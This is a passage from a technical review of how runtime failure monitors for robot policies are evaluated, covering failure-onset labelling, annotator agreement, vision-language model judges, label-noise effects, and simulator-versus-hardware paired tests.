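| 6 s | 2 s early | 8 s early | 11 s early |
| 10 s | 2 s late | 4 s early | 7 s early |
| 15 s | 7 s late | 1 s late | 2 s early |
| 20 s | 12 s late | 6 s late | 3 s late |

If evaluators count one result per rollout, all four alarms are true positives, including the one at 6 seconds, before anything had gone wrong. If they score individual steps and label every step from the onset on as a failure, the alarm at 10 seconds is correct under the first definition and false under the other two. An operator who wants to save the beads needs an alarm far enough before 14 seconds to react. An alarm at 15 seconds comes before the visible spill but too late to prevent it.

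Whether an alarm is correct also depends on how the run ends. If the robot had detected the poor grip, tried again and succeeded, the alarm at 10 seconds would have been a false alarm, even though the rollout was identical up to that point. Dong and colleagues account for this by defining the onset as the earliest deviation from which the robot never recovers. Identifying it requires the whole recording, which a runtime monitor never has.

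Some failures have no obvious start, as when a policy freezes or keeps missing the object until time runs out. For *SAFE*, annotators marked the moment when they would have taken over, which in practice was a few seconds after the robot got stuck or after a few failed grasps. If the robot looked fine but ran out of time, they marked the end of the rollout, so any alarm on that rollout counted as early. They marked failure times only in failed rollouts, although successful ones can also contain brief signs of trouble.

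Other papers use different rules to decide when a run failed. Ma and colleagues mark the first step at which the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) takes the earlier of two times. One is when the robot last lost its grip on the relevant object. The other is a deadline for a stage missing from the failed rollout, set at the point when 90% of successful rollouts had completed that stage. That rule is repeatable, but the second of these times depends on how fast the policy normally works. *WorldGuide* (2026) has a vision-language model choose the time and instructs it to give its best estimate, rather than leave the answer blank, when the moment is mildly ambiguous, so the data don't show which of the recorded times are uncertain.

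Alarms often fall far from the annotated onset. Dong and colleagues ran four runtime detectors on recordings that averaged 12 seconds. For the three detectors trained without onset labels, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.3 seconds, and at most 1.7% of first alarms fell within half a second of the onset. For the fourth, which was trained on onset labels from the same collection, 19% of first alarms fell within that window. Two detectors were usually early and one was usually late, but correcting each for its typical error helped little because the errors varied widely. An average lead time can therefore hide a mixture of very early and very late alarms.

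A very early alarm is also hard to interpret. *SAFE* reports that its monitor flagged 40% of one policy's failures in LIBERO after the first step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the monitor was probably responding to the difficulty of the task or starting position.

### Do human annotators agree?

Few studies publish agreement figures for robot failures, and even fewer do so for physical robots. The available figures suggest that people agree well on simple outcomes. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 of Lyu and colleagues' simulated rollouts and matched the first on 95.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), would be about 0.91 if both annotators marked the same share as successful. If the two made independent mistakes at the same rate, each was wrong about 2.4% of the time, though mistakes that both made would not show up as disagreements.

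People can also agree on how well a robot succeeded. In *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers graded 908 successful test cases as high, medium or low quality, with a reported kappa of 85%.

Agreement on timing varies more. In a study by Dong and colleagues, six annotators' onset times differed by 50 milliseconds on average, and their labels for the type of failure agreed 94% of the time. The annotators had a written onset rule for each of ten failure types and could inspect the gripper's recorded signals next to the video. Physical contact is also easy to time consistently. When one annotator in *RoboInF* (2026) marked 24 contact events again at least a day later, the times differed by 52 milliseconds on average.

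Annotators agree less when events are less sharply defined. For *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators made two independent passes over 914 robot videos generated by world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. Kappa was 0.74 for whether a failure occurred. The time spans marked in the two passes had an average overlap of 0.61 (the time both spans covered divided by the time either covered). Two ten-second spans starting about 2.4 seconds apart would have the same overlap. On clips longer than 80 seconds, kappa fell to 0.63 and the overlap to 0.50.

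Clear rules and sensor data probably explain part of the difference from Dong and colleagues' result, but the videos and the labelling tasks also differed. Precise agreement shows that annotators applied a rule consistently, but the rule may not have picked the moment when an operator would have needed an alarm.

### Vision-language models as judges

Reviewing every rollout by hand is slow, so many researchers give the recording and instruction to a vision-language model and ask whether the robot succeeded. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) is the broadest test of this practice. It includes 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 physical and two simulated, with 1,176 failures and 1,021 successes. About three quarters of the failures happened naturally. In the rest, someone deliberately made a mistake or altered a recording or its label afterwards.

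The labels came from the original sources. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the attempts by hand and replaced those whose labels were wrong or ambiguous. They also left out the "suboptimal" rollouts from ArmnetBench, which removed some of the cases hardest to judge.

Of the 13 models tested, six are general-purpose vision-language models, two were trained for robot work and five were trained specifically to detect failures. The scores below are balanced accuracies, averaged so that each source counts equally. The averages exclude one source because it contained only failures.

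| Judge | Training | All sources | Physical | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | general | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | general | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | general | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | general | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Guardian | failure detection | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| RoboFAC-7B | failure detection | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The best judge was wrong about a quarter of the time. All five specialised detectors scored below the general-purpose models they were built from, though for two of them the gap was negligible. RoboFAC-7B's reported accuracy of 80.6% is misleading because 79.7% of the rollouts in its test set were failures. On a balanced sample of 60 rollouts, it correctly labelled all 30 failures but also labelled 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

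Accuracy depended mainly on what the model had to see to judge an attempt. Models did well when an object's position showed whether the attempt had succeeded, and poorly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No model exceeded 0.60 accuracy on assembly tasks, and with only 124 attempts in that group, even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

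Navasardyan and colleagues also read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that it tended to label a run a success when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as visible inside the bowl. In another, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera while two other views showed them on the table, and Gemma again labelled the run a success. The researchers followed no fixed protocol for this reading and covered only a small share of the errors.

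More computation helped only a little. A majority vote of the three best models scored 0.78. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 judgements but turning 160 correct ones wrong.

#### Real and simulated videos

The 13 models ranked almost identically on physical and simulated videos, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and simulated videos were only about 1.3 points easier on average. The correlation is high partly because the best and worst models are far apart. Simulated videos could still rank two similar models in the wrong order. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking beat GPT-4o by seven points on simulated videos but trailed it by one on physical videos.

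The comparison also does not isolate the effect of simulation, because there were only two simulated sources, their tasks differed from the physical ones, and their labels came from simulator rules. Still, FailBench provides no evidence that automatic judges perform far worse on real footage. They have much the same difficulties there as in simulation.

#### Newer judges and other biases

Newer models do better on at least some data. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged Lyu and colleagues' simulated rollouts directly, it agreed with the human annotator on 86% of them. Agreement rose to 97% when the model used the instruction, the starting scene and a generated picture of the goal to write down the conditions for success before checking the final frames. With a smaller model, agreement was 83% when the conditions were based on the instruction alone, 88% when the starting scene was added, and 97%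 when the generated picture was added as well. Lyu and colleagues have not tested the method on physical robots.

Fine-tuned judges can work well on episodes similar to their training data. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports a balanced accuracy of 95.2% for a fine-tuned judge on 268 new episodes from a familiar model of robot. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar labs and robots, its ROC-AUC was 0.890, slightly below the 0.900 of the model before fine-tuning.

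A judge can also lean towards failure. *OSCAR* (2026) compared GPT-5's verdicts with human labels on 100 physical robot clips, half of them successful. GPT-5 recognised 45 of the 50 failures but only 33 of the 50 successes. Anyone using such a judge needs to check both kinds of error on their own robot.

### What wrong labels do to a monitor's score

Suppose 40 of 200 rollouts fail, and a perfect monitor raises an alarm on exactly those 40. Now suppose 5% of the labels in each group are wrong, so two failures are labeled "success" and eight successes are labeled "failure".

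There are now 46 labelled failures, of which 38 are real and eight are mistaken. The monitor raised an alarm on the 38 real ones, so its measured detection rate is 83%. It also raised alarms on two of the 154 labelled successes, so its measured false alarm rate is 1.3%. If 10% of the labels are wrong, these rates become 69% and 2.7%.

In general, if a share f of rollouts really fail and a share e of the labels are wrong, a perfect monitor has a measured detection rate of

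f(1 − e) / ( f(1 − e) + (1 − f)e )

and a measured false alarm rate of

fe / ( fe + (1 − f)(1 − e) )

| Rollouts that really fail | Detection rate, 5% wrong | False alarm rate, 5% wrong | Detection rate, 10% wrong | False alarm rate, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 83% | 1.3% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 95% | 5% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% | 97% | 31% |

When failures are rare, successes mislabelled as failures make up a large share of the labelled failures and lower the measured detection rate. When evaluators stage conditions so difficult that most rollouts fail, failures mislabelled as successes raise the measured false alarm rate instead. The same monitor and annotator can therefore produce very different results under easy and hard conditions.

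Wrong labels lower an imperfect monitor's measured accuracy in the same way. The hypothetical towel-folding monitor caught 80% of 20 failures and raised false alarms on 10% of 30 successes. If 10% of the labels were wrong, then on average its measured detection rate would fall to 70%, its false-alarm rate would rise to 15%, and its balanced accuracy would fall from 85% to 78%.

Real label errors can be much larger than 10%. A perfect monitor scored against GPT-5's verdicts on the 100 clips in *OSCAR* would appear to catch 73% of failures and raise false alarms on 13% of successes. Scored against the simulator labels that Lyu and colleagues examined, it would appear to catch 60% of failures and raise false alarms on 21% of successes. If people then labelled the hardware test carefully, the monitor would seem to perform better on the physical robot, even though only the labels had improved.

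All these calculations assume that label errors are independent of the monitor's errors. Shared errors can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a robot fails 20 times, and five of the failures are pegs that stop just short of their holes. If the annotator marks those five as successes and the monitor flags only the other 15, it appears to have caught 15 of 15 failures instead of 15 of 20. Shared errors are a particular risk when a vision-language model labels the rollouts and the same model, or another one, is part of the monitor.

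Wrong labels also affect calibration. If the threshold is set to the highest score among 19 calibration rollouts labelled as successes, a single mislabelled failure can raise it and make the monitor miss similar failures later. If 5% of labelled successes are really failures, there is a 62% chance that the calibration set contains at least one such failure.

### When the length of a rollout gives away the answer

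Even with correct labels, an evaluation can be misleading if the length of a rollout reveals its outcome. LIBERO stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds, but lets a failing robot continue until the time limit. Suppose the limit is 500 steps and successes take between 180 and 320. A monitor that only counts steps would give every failure a final score of 500 and every success a lower one. Its ROC-AUC would be 1, even though it used no information about the robot.

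A monitor can benefit from this without anyone intending it. One version of the *SAFE* classifier adds a positive number to its score at every step, so longer rollouts tend to end with higher scores. Taking a rollout's highest score across all steps also favours longer rollouts.

For its LIBERO comparison, *SAFE* finds the shortest rollout for each task and compares all rollouts of that task at that step. In the example, this would be step 180, where the step counter would give every rollout the same score and have a ROC-AUC of 0.5. The drawback is that if the robot drops an object at step 250, the comparison ends before the monitor could have detected it.

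The physical tests avoided the problem by fixing the length of each rollout in advance. Each task on the Franka arm had its own limit, from 200 steps for pressing a button to 500 for unfolding a cloth, and every rollout ran to that limit whether or not the robot had succeeded. *ArmnetBench v0.1* had no standard time limits, so the operator decided when to stop. If operators cut short attempts that look hopeless, or give a struggling robot extra time, the length of a recording reflects their judgment of how the attempt was going.

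Even when all rollouts have the same fixed length, a recording that continues after an early success shows a finished task, such as a ball already in its bowl. A monitor that recognises this can separate successes from failures by the final step without having given any useful warning. Comparing scores at several earlier times would distinguish such a monitor from one that gives useful warning. Scoring a simple step counter alongside the real monitors would show whether rollout length still predicts the outcome.

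## Paired tests in a simulator and on a physical car

Simulated and physical tests of a monitor usually differ in their tasks, failures and labels, so a gap between the two scores is hard to interpret. A paired test removes most of these differences by running the same conditions in simulation and on the physical robot. In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella did this with a self-driving model car and its digital twin, a simulation built to match a particular robot and its surroundings.

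### The car and its twin

The Donkey Car is a 1:16 scale radio-controlled car that steers itself using images from a front camera. Its track was 11 metres long and 52 centimetres wide, with three right-hand bends and one left-hand bend. Stocco and colleagues built the simulated track from a photograph of the real one and matched the simulated camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the physical camera's.

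The researchers tested three published driving networks, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. They trained one copy of each on 30 manually driven laps in the simulator and another on 30 manually driven laps on the physical track. All six copies then completed 50 laps in the environment they were trained in without leaving the road. Separate training let each copy learn the environment it would drive in, but it also means that every comparison between the simulator and the physical track is between two networks with different weights.

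The simulator always knows how far the car is from the centre of the road. The physical car had no sensor for this, so Stocco and colleagues estimated it from the camera images:

1. They drove the simulated car along five lines, from one edge of the road to the other, and saved 5,362 images with the exact position for each.
2. They trained a CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another without needing matched pairs, to make simulated images look like real ones.
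3. They translated the saved images and kept the position labels.
4. They trained another network to estimate the position from the translated images, then ran it on real ones.

On 6,638 real images with known positions, the average error was 2.34 centimetres, or 4% of the road's width. The car stood still for these images, on the same five lines used in training, so the error may be larger when the car is moving.

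Stocco and colleagues also measured each network's uncertainty, the experiment's closest equivalent to a monitor's score. They used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stays on while the car drives, the network gives a slightly different steering angle each time it processes the same image. They used the variance of those angles as the uncertainty, and a high value suggests the image is unfamiliar.

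### A threshold set in the wrong world

In normal driving, the steering angles in the simulator and on the physical car were statistically indistinguishable, but the paths differed. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, possibly because real images are noisier and real motors respond with a delay. Comparing only the networks' outputs would have wrongly suggested that the driving was the same.

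Uncertainty was higher on the physical car for all three networks, although the difference was negligible for DAVE-2, small for Chauffeur and large for Epoch. Stocco and colleagues also measured it differently, running each image through the network 64 times in simulation but only 16 times on the car, where GPU memory was limited. Using fewer passes makes individual readings noisier. If the predicted angles are normally distributed, a variance estimated from 16 passes has a typical error of about 37%, compared with 18% for 64 passes. The extra noise probably doesn't explain the higher average on the car.

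Higher uncertainty on the car means that an alarm threshold set in simulation will produce more false alarms. Suppose the threshold is at the 99.9th percentile of simulated readings. At 20 images a second, normal simulated driving would exceed it once every 50 seconds on average. If physical readings have the same bell-shaped spread but are 0.8 standard deviations higher, conventionally a "large" effect, they would exceed it about once every 4.5 seconds. A lap takes about 8 seconds at the car's top speed, so the monitor would raise a false alarm on most or all laps.

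The detection rate would probably rise too, because scores before failures would also be higher. If every score rose by the same amount, ROC-AUC would not change, so a study that reported only ROC-AUC would not reveal the problem. Recalibrating the threshold on successful physical runs would fix it.

Scores can also shift the other way. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulated car with a real one in a J-turn, in which a reversing car spins round to face forwards. For safety, the real trials had a top speed of 5.6 metres per second, against 12.8 in simulation. On a path of the same curvature, a car's rate of turn is proportional to its speed. A rate-of-turn alarm threshold set in the simulator would therefore be more than twice as high as it should be for the real trials, and the monitor could miss failures. Dividing the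 rate of turn by speed corrects this, while measures of the path's shape needed no correction.

### Do the same conditions cause failures?

To make the networks fail, Stocco and colleagues altered the camera images while the car was driving. They used 19 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity, which gave 285 conditions across three networks. Another 36 conditions used adversarial images, in which a pattern computed from the network's training images pushes the steering to one side. The car drove one lap under each condition in each world, for a total of 642 laps.

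| Outcome under image corruption | Simulated laps | Physical laps |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed on the road | 88 | 79 |
| Left the road but recovered | 45 | 15 |
| Left the road and did not recover | 152 | 191 |

Overall failure rates were similar, at 69% in simulation and 72% on the physical car, but results often differed within individual conditions. Stocco and colleagues gave each lap a severity score from 0 to 15, based on whether the car left the road, whether it recovered and how early it failed. The simulated and physical laps received the same score in 165 of the 285 conditions (58%). The physical lap was worse in 76 and the simulated lap in 44.

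The difference between simulated and physical results depended on the type of corruption. When brightness, contrast or colour saturation changed, the car stayed on the road in 18 of 45 simulated laps but only 7 of 45 physical ones. When image resolution was reduced, the physical car did slightly better, with 35 successes against 30 in the simulator.

Adversarial images were more harmful in simulation than on the physical car. The simulated and physical laps were equally severe in 20 of the 36 conditions, and the simulated lap was worse in the other 16. Chauffeur stayed on the road in all 12 physical laps under attack but in only four of the simulated ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that natural variation in real images weakens the attack. A single correction factor for the simulator would not work, because it understated the effect of most corruptions and overstated the effect of attacks.

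Some of the mismatches are probably due to chance, because each condition was run only once in each world. If a car fails 70% of the time under a given condition in both worlds, one lap in each will give different outcomes 42% of the time. Repeating laps within each world would have shown how much of the disagreement came from the simulator.

The corruptions were also digital, even on the physical car. Software added the fog after the camera had captured a clear image, so the experiment did not test how real fog or glare affects the camera. All the laps took place on the track used for training, with no other vehicles.

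### Choosing which tests to repeat on the car

Physical tests are slow, so Stocco and colleagues asked whether they could use uncertainty in simulation to choose which tests to repeat on the car. They selected laps with uncertainty above the median from the simulated laps that had succeeded. Their test-selection table covers 86 laps, slightly fewer than the successes counted above.

| Uncertainty in simulation | Failed on the physical car | Succeeded on the physical car |
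|---|---|---|
| Above the median, so repeat the test | 21 | 21 |
| Below the median, so skip it | 4 | 40 |

If selecting a test counts as an alarm, the detection rate is 21 of 25, or 84%, and the false alarm rate is 21 of 61, or 34%. Selecting the same number of tests at random would have found about 12 of the failures, so simulated uncertainty was informative.

Stocco and colleagues say the method saves about 51% of the tests and misses just 5% of the severe failures, those in which the car did not recover. The method saves about half the tests because it uses the median, which always has that effect. The 5% is the four missed failures divided by all 86 tests, but only 21 of those tests ended in severe failure, so the method missed 19% of them. The paper also overstates the time saved, which it gives as about 13 hours. Skipping 44 tests at five minutes each would save less than four hours.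 The published figure matches what the method would save if each network had 100 tests.

The combined result also depends heavily on DAVE-2, for which the method selected 14 of 16 failures and only 4 of 21 successes. For Chauffeur, it selected 6 of 8 failures but also 9 of 22 successes. For Epoch, it selected the only failure and 8 of 18 successes.

The score was an average over a finished simulated lap, and the failure it predicted happened later, to a different copy of the network, so this was not a test of a runtime monitor. The selection results don't show whether uncertainty on the physical car rose before the car left the road, or whether it rose early enough to stop the car.

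### Finding out which part of the simulation is wrong

Stocco's group later used a Donkey Car to separate errors in simulated images from errors in simulated movement. In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco compared full simulation and ordinary physical driving with two hybrids. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car moves around a real room while its driving software receives simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality testing, the software receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added.

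They tested a camera-based network trained on real images and a conventional system that used a depth sensor to find obstacles. The table shows failed runs out of total runs.

| Test | Driving system | Physical | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles | Camera network | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Easy obstacles | Depth sensor | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
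| Hard obstacles | Camera network | 0/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Hard obstacles | Depth sensor | 4/8 | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera network | 3/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 3/3 |
| Unfamiliar room | Depth sensor | 0/3 | 0/3 | not tested | 0/3 |

With hard obstacles, full simulation made the camera network look much worse than it was and the depth-sensor system look better. In the unfamiliar room, full simulation hid the camera network's failures. Mixed reality matched the physical failure count in every row, though each row has only a few runs.

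The main problem was perception. When both cars received the same throttle commands, the simulated car's distance was off by 87 centimetres on a 2.87-metre run. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing cut this error to 1 centimetre, but the camera network still failed every run with hard obstacles. The depth-sensor system's failures also came from perception, because it completed all eight runs in both the simulator and the real world when Lambertenghi and colleagues gave it the exact obstacle positions.

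This matters for monitors that score camera images. Every simulated image may differ from the real images used to train a network, so a monitor that measures unfamiliarity could raise alarms throughout a simulated test, whether or not the car was about to fail. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing has the same problem. Mixed reality largely avoids it but requires a physical car and, in this experiment, a motion-capture system. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that researchers have assessed many driving monitors only in simulators, and propose testing them with the hybrid methods.

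### When a simulated success is weak evidence

A paired test of a four-wheeled rover makes it clearer how to interpret each simulated result. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search*, Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta (2026) used an algorithm to search for small patches of image noise that would make the rover leave its track. They chose 60 of these patches, half of which had caused failures in simulation, and tested each one once on the physical rover. They then compared each physical result with two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons.

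| Simulated result | Physical failure | Physical success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 58 | 3 |
| Success | 28 | 31 |

When a test failed in simulation, the physical rover also failed 95% of the time. Success in simulation was a poor predictor of success on the rover, which still failed in 47% of those comparisons.

Sohail and colleagues report that simulation found 67% of the physical failures, but this figure depends on which perturbations they chose to test physically. In simulation, about 70% of all the perturbations their method generated caused failures, but only about half of those chosen for physical testing did. If the rates in the table held for the full set, simulation would have found about 82% of the physical failures.

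The missed failures could be due to the simulator, but also to differences in track shape and in the criteria for leaving the track. The simulated track was a large oval, while the physical track was U-shaped with tighter turns. In simulation, the rover failed when its centre was too far from the middle of the road. On the physical track, it failed when both front wheels had crossed the line and the camera could no longer see it.

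Full tables like this one are rare. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of differences between simulated and real driving. Of these, 132 made direct or matched comparisons, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They call for paired benchmarks that publish all four combinations of simulated and physical outcomes.

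Adding simulators to such a benchmark does not replace its tests on a physical car. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two general-purpose driving simulators and reports that together they predict failures better than either does alone. However, these are failures of the Donkey Car's digital twin, not of a physical car, and two simulators can agree because they share the same error.

### Putting the failure predictor in both worlds

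Most of these experiments pair driving outcomes rather than monitor alarms. *Failure Prediction from Limited Hardware Demonstrations* (2024) comes closer because it studies a failure predictor, for a robot arm and a small racing car. When built from simulation alone, the predictor was 11% accurate on one platform and 36% on the other. Adding a small amount of hardware data raised its accuracy to 89% and 100%.

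An accuracy of 11% is far worse than guessing on a balanced yes-or-no question. It suggests the test concentrated on cases where the hardware behaved differently from the simulator, which were the failures the method was designed to find. The figures are therefore a poor guide to accuracy under ordinary conditions. The predictor also uses a scenario's settings as its input, so it can flag a planned run as risky but cannot detect that a run in progress is going wrong.

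Xu and colleagues and *SAFE* both tested runtime monitors in simulation and on robots, but with different tasks in each. A fully paired test would record, for every condition, whether the policy failed and whether the monitor raised an alarm, both in simulation and on the robot. If the detection rate were lower on hardware, evaluators could then tell whether the monitor was missing failures that it caught in simulation or the robot was failing in ways that the simulator never produced.

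### Simulators that predict policy success

Researchers have compared simulators with hardware more often for robot arms, but usually to find out which policy is best. SIMPLER, presented in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), recreates real test scenes in simulation and compares the results with those from the physical robot using two measures. Pearson correlation measures how closely simulated and real success rates follow a straight line. Mean maximum rank violation measures how serious the simulator's ranking mistakes are. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. The measure averages the largest violation for each policy.

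Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 70% and 30% of real rollouts, and in 50%, 60% and 20% of simulated ones. The simulator ranks the first two in the wrong order, and they differ by 10 points on the robot. The largest violations for the three policies are therefore 10, 10 and 0 points, and the average is 6.7 points, or 0.067. The simulated success rates are 10 to 30 points too low, but this does not affect the average.

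Pearson correlation can also be high when the simulated success rates are wrong, and it is unstable when the policies have similar real success rates, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out. *AutoEval* (2025) reports that automated tests on a real robot matched human-run physical tests more closely than SIMPLER's results did.

Two papers on newer simulators report strong agreement between simulated and physical results. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scene with a neural network that generates the robot's camera views. Across eight policies, its scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the physical results from RoboArena. *SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues, 2026) builds digital twins from videos and reports an average correlation of 0.911 and a rank violation of 0.018 over seven tasks.

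Even perfect agreement on these measures would not show that a simulator is suitable for testing monitors. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 100%, 80% and 60%, but simulated rates of 50%, 30% and 10%. The correlation is 1 and the rank violation is zero, but the first policy fails in half of its simulated rollouts and in none of the physical ones. Testing a monitor for that policy in simulation would measure how well the monitor detects failures that do not occur on the physical robot.

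The direction of the error also varies between simulators. In *SO-101 Bench* (2026), every policy did 9 to 31 percentage points better in simulation. In *DREAM* (2026), success rates were 7 to 14 points lower in simulation than in reality in all but one case. Both papers report that comparisons between policies in simulation still held on the robot.

*SO-101 Bench* also compares individual rollouts. Simulated and physical outcomes agreed in 56% to 91% of pairs, depending on the policy. In 57 of the 67 disagreements, the policy succeeded in simulation but failed on the robot. One policy, GR00T N1.7, put a single object in a bin in all nine simulated rollouts but in only three of nine physical ones. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the robot could easily knock it out of place. A monitor tested only in that simulator would rarely or never have encountered this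 failure.

A simulated rollout and a real one may both fail, but for different reasons. *SC3-Eval* (2026) therefore checks whether they have the same type of failure: not following the instruction, not lifting the object or not placing it correctly. This comparison is more useful for monitors, which often detect some kinds of failure much better than others, but it does not compare the monitors' scores. If a simulated tabletop has an unfamiliar texture, a monitor that scores images could give every simulated rollout a high score, even if the robot grasps the object as it would in reality.

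*MANIGUARD* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot arms, could support such a comparison. Each policy runs 30 times in a familiar scene and 30 times in changed scenes, both in simulation and on a physical robot. In half of the changed physical runs, the target object looks different, and in the other half, the objects are in new places. Running a monitor on recordings of the simulated and physical runs would give its detection and false alarm rates in each setting, for the same policy and closely matched scenes.

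## Laboratory trials with staged changes to the scene

Experimenters can test a monitor on hardware by changing something in the robot's surroundings, running the policy, and recording which rollouts fail and which set off an alarm. This is quicker than building an accurate digital twin, and the robot, cameras and physics are all real. However, the experimenters choose every change, and the results depend heavily on their choices.

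### Making a scene unfamiliar

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) sorts staged changes by whether they alter the policy's camera images, its written instruction or the movements it needs to succeed. One change can alter several of these. The table applies this idea to common changes that leave the instruction alone.

| Staged change | Example | Camera images | Movements needed |
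|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | A coloured lamp | Different | Same |
| Distractor | A toy beside the task objects | Different | Same |
| Object colour | A green towel instead of a white one | Different | Same |
| Camera position | A camera raised by 10 cm | Different | Same |
| Starting position | A chair turned away from the table | Different | Different |
| Table height | A table a few centimetres higher | Different | Different |
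| Hidden property | A heavier object that looks the same | Same | Different |

In the first four rows, the robot can succeed by moving exactly as it normally would. If the change does not affect the policy's actions, it is harmless novelty, but a monitor that scores how unfamiliar the images are may still raise a false alarm. With a heavier object, the images look normal until the robot starts to struggle, so the same monitor has no early sign to detect.

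Gao and colleagues tested three open VLAs on four tasks and 55 altered versions of them, with five rollouts per policy and condition. The policies generally handled purely visual changes, except camera moves, better than changes that required new movements. A test that only changes the lighting or adds toys to the scene will therefore tend to produce many successes and few failures, so it can measure a monitor's false alarms better than its detection of failures. Moving the task objects tends to produce more failures and fewer successes, which makes detection easier to measure than false alarms.

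None of the taxonomy's 22 types covers a person interfering halfway through a rollout, as when the experimenter in Xu and colleagues' study pulled the towel away after the first fold. Such interference is useful for testing monitors because the rollout starts normally, so a monitor cannot catch the problem just by recognising an odd starting image.

According to Gao and colleagues, researchers usually explain little about how they chose their test conditions. Staged changes also tend to be simpler than real ones, because experimenters often make one change at a time, as Gao and colleagues do deliberately. A real kitchen in the evening may combine dim light, a moved table and a new cup. Copying a scene from another laboratory can introduce unintended changes, because the copy may differ slightly from the original. Gao and colleagues avoided this by collecting new demonstrations in their own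 test scene and defining every change relative to those demonstrations.

It can also be unclear how unfamiliar a scene is to the policy. In Xu and colleagues' towel test, the blue spatula was new to the policy, but crumpled towels appeared in under about 15% of the training data. They classed the pulled towel as a difficult but familiar condition because some demonstrations included similar recoveries.

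### Forecasting which changes will do harm

Experimenters cannot easily guess which changes will make a policy fail. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that picks up objects, trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres nearly destroyed the policy's performance, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The accompanying table also includes two of Xu and colleagues' staged scenes.

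| Task | Staged change | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up objects | Different table height | About 65% | About 10% |
| Picking up objects | Person close to the table | About 65% | About the same |
| Folding a towel | Crumpled towel and spatula | 96% | 58% |
| Wiping up a spill | Green towel instead of white or grey | 82% | 52% |

Xu and colleagues write in their captions that the robot typically fails in the last two scenes, but it succeeded in more than half of the rollouts in both. This mixture is useful for testing a monitor because it includes failures to detect and successes in unfamiliar conditions that should not set off an alarm.

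Majumdar and colleagues tried to predict the damage without running the robot in the changed scene. They call this predictive red teaming, after the practice of attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Their method has four steps:

1. Take starting images from ordinary rollouts and ask an image-editing model to make one change, such as adding a black bin at the edge of the mat. The model makes four versions of each image, and a vision-language model picks the best or rejects them all.
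2. Run each edited image through the policy and extract the policy's internal features. Compare them with the features of starting images from training, and average the distances to the closest few.
3. Set a threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it equals the policy's ordinary failure rate, which was about 35%.
4. Use the share of edited images below the threshold as the predicted success rate. If 80 of 100 edited images are above it, the prediction is 20%.

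The distance in step 2 is 1 − (a · b)/(‖a‖‖b‖), where a and b are the two lists of features. These features come from the policy itself, so a large visual change can produce a small distance if training has made the policy insensitive to that change. This probably helps explain why the method correctly ranked a changed table height as worse than a nearby person.

The hardware check covered twelve changes and two policies, with at least 20 rollouts for each combination. The changes included three lighting colours, three table background colours and four distracting objects, and the other two were to the person and the table height. The correlations between predicted and measured rankings were 0.8 and 0.7 for the two policies. On average, the predicted success rates were off by 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other.

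Majumdar and colleagues describe these errors as roughly what would be expected from noise in 20 rollouts. That is reasonable for the first policy. Even if the method predicted every underlying rate correctly, sampling noise in the 20 rollouts and 100 edited images could produce an average error of up to about 10 points, but it would not normally produce an error of 19 points.

The image editing was probably not the main source of error. When Majumdar and colleagues ran the same detector on about 20 real starting images per condition, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. They note that fewer images make the estimate noisier, but using real photographs clearly did not eliminate the error. The harder problem is that an unfamiliar starting image does not always lead to failure.

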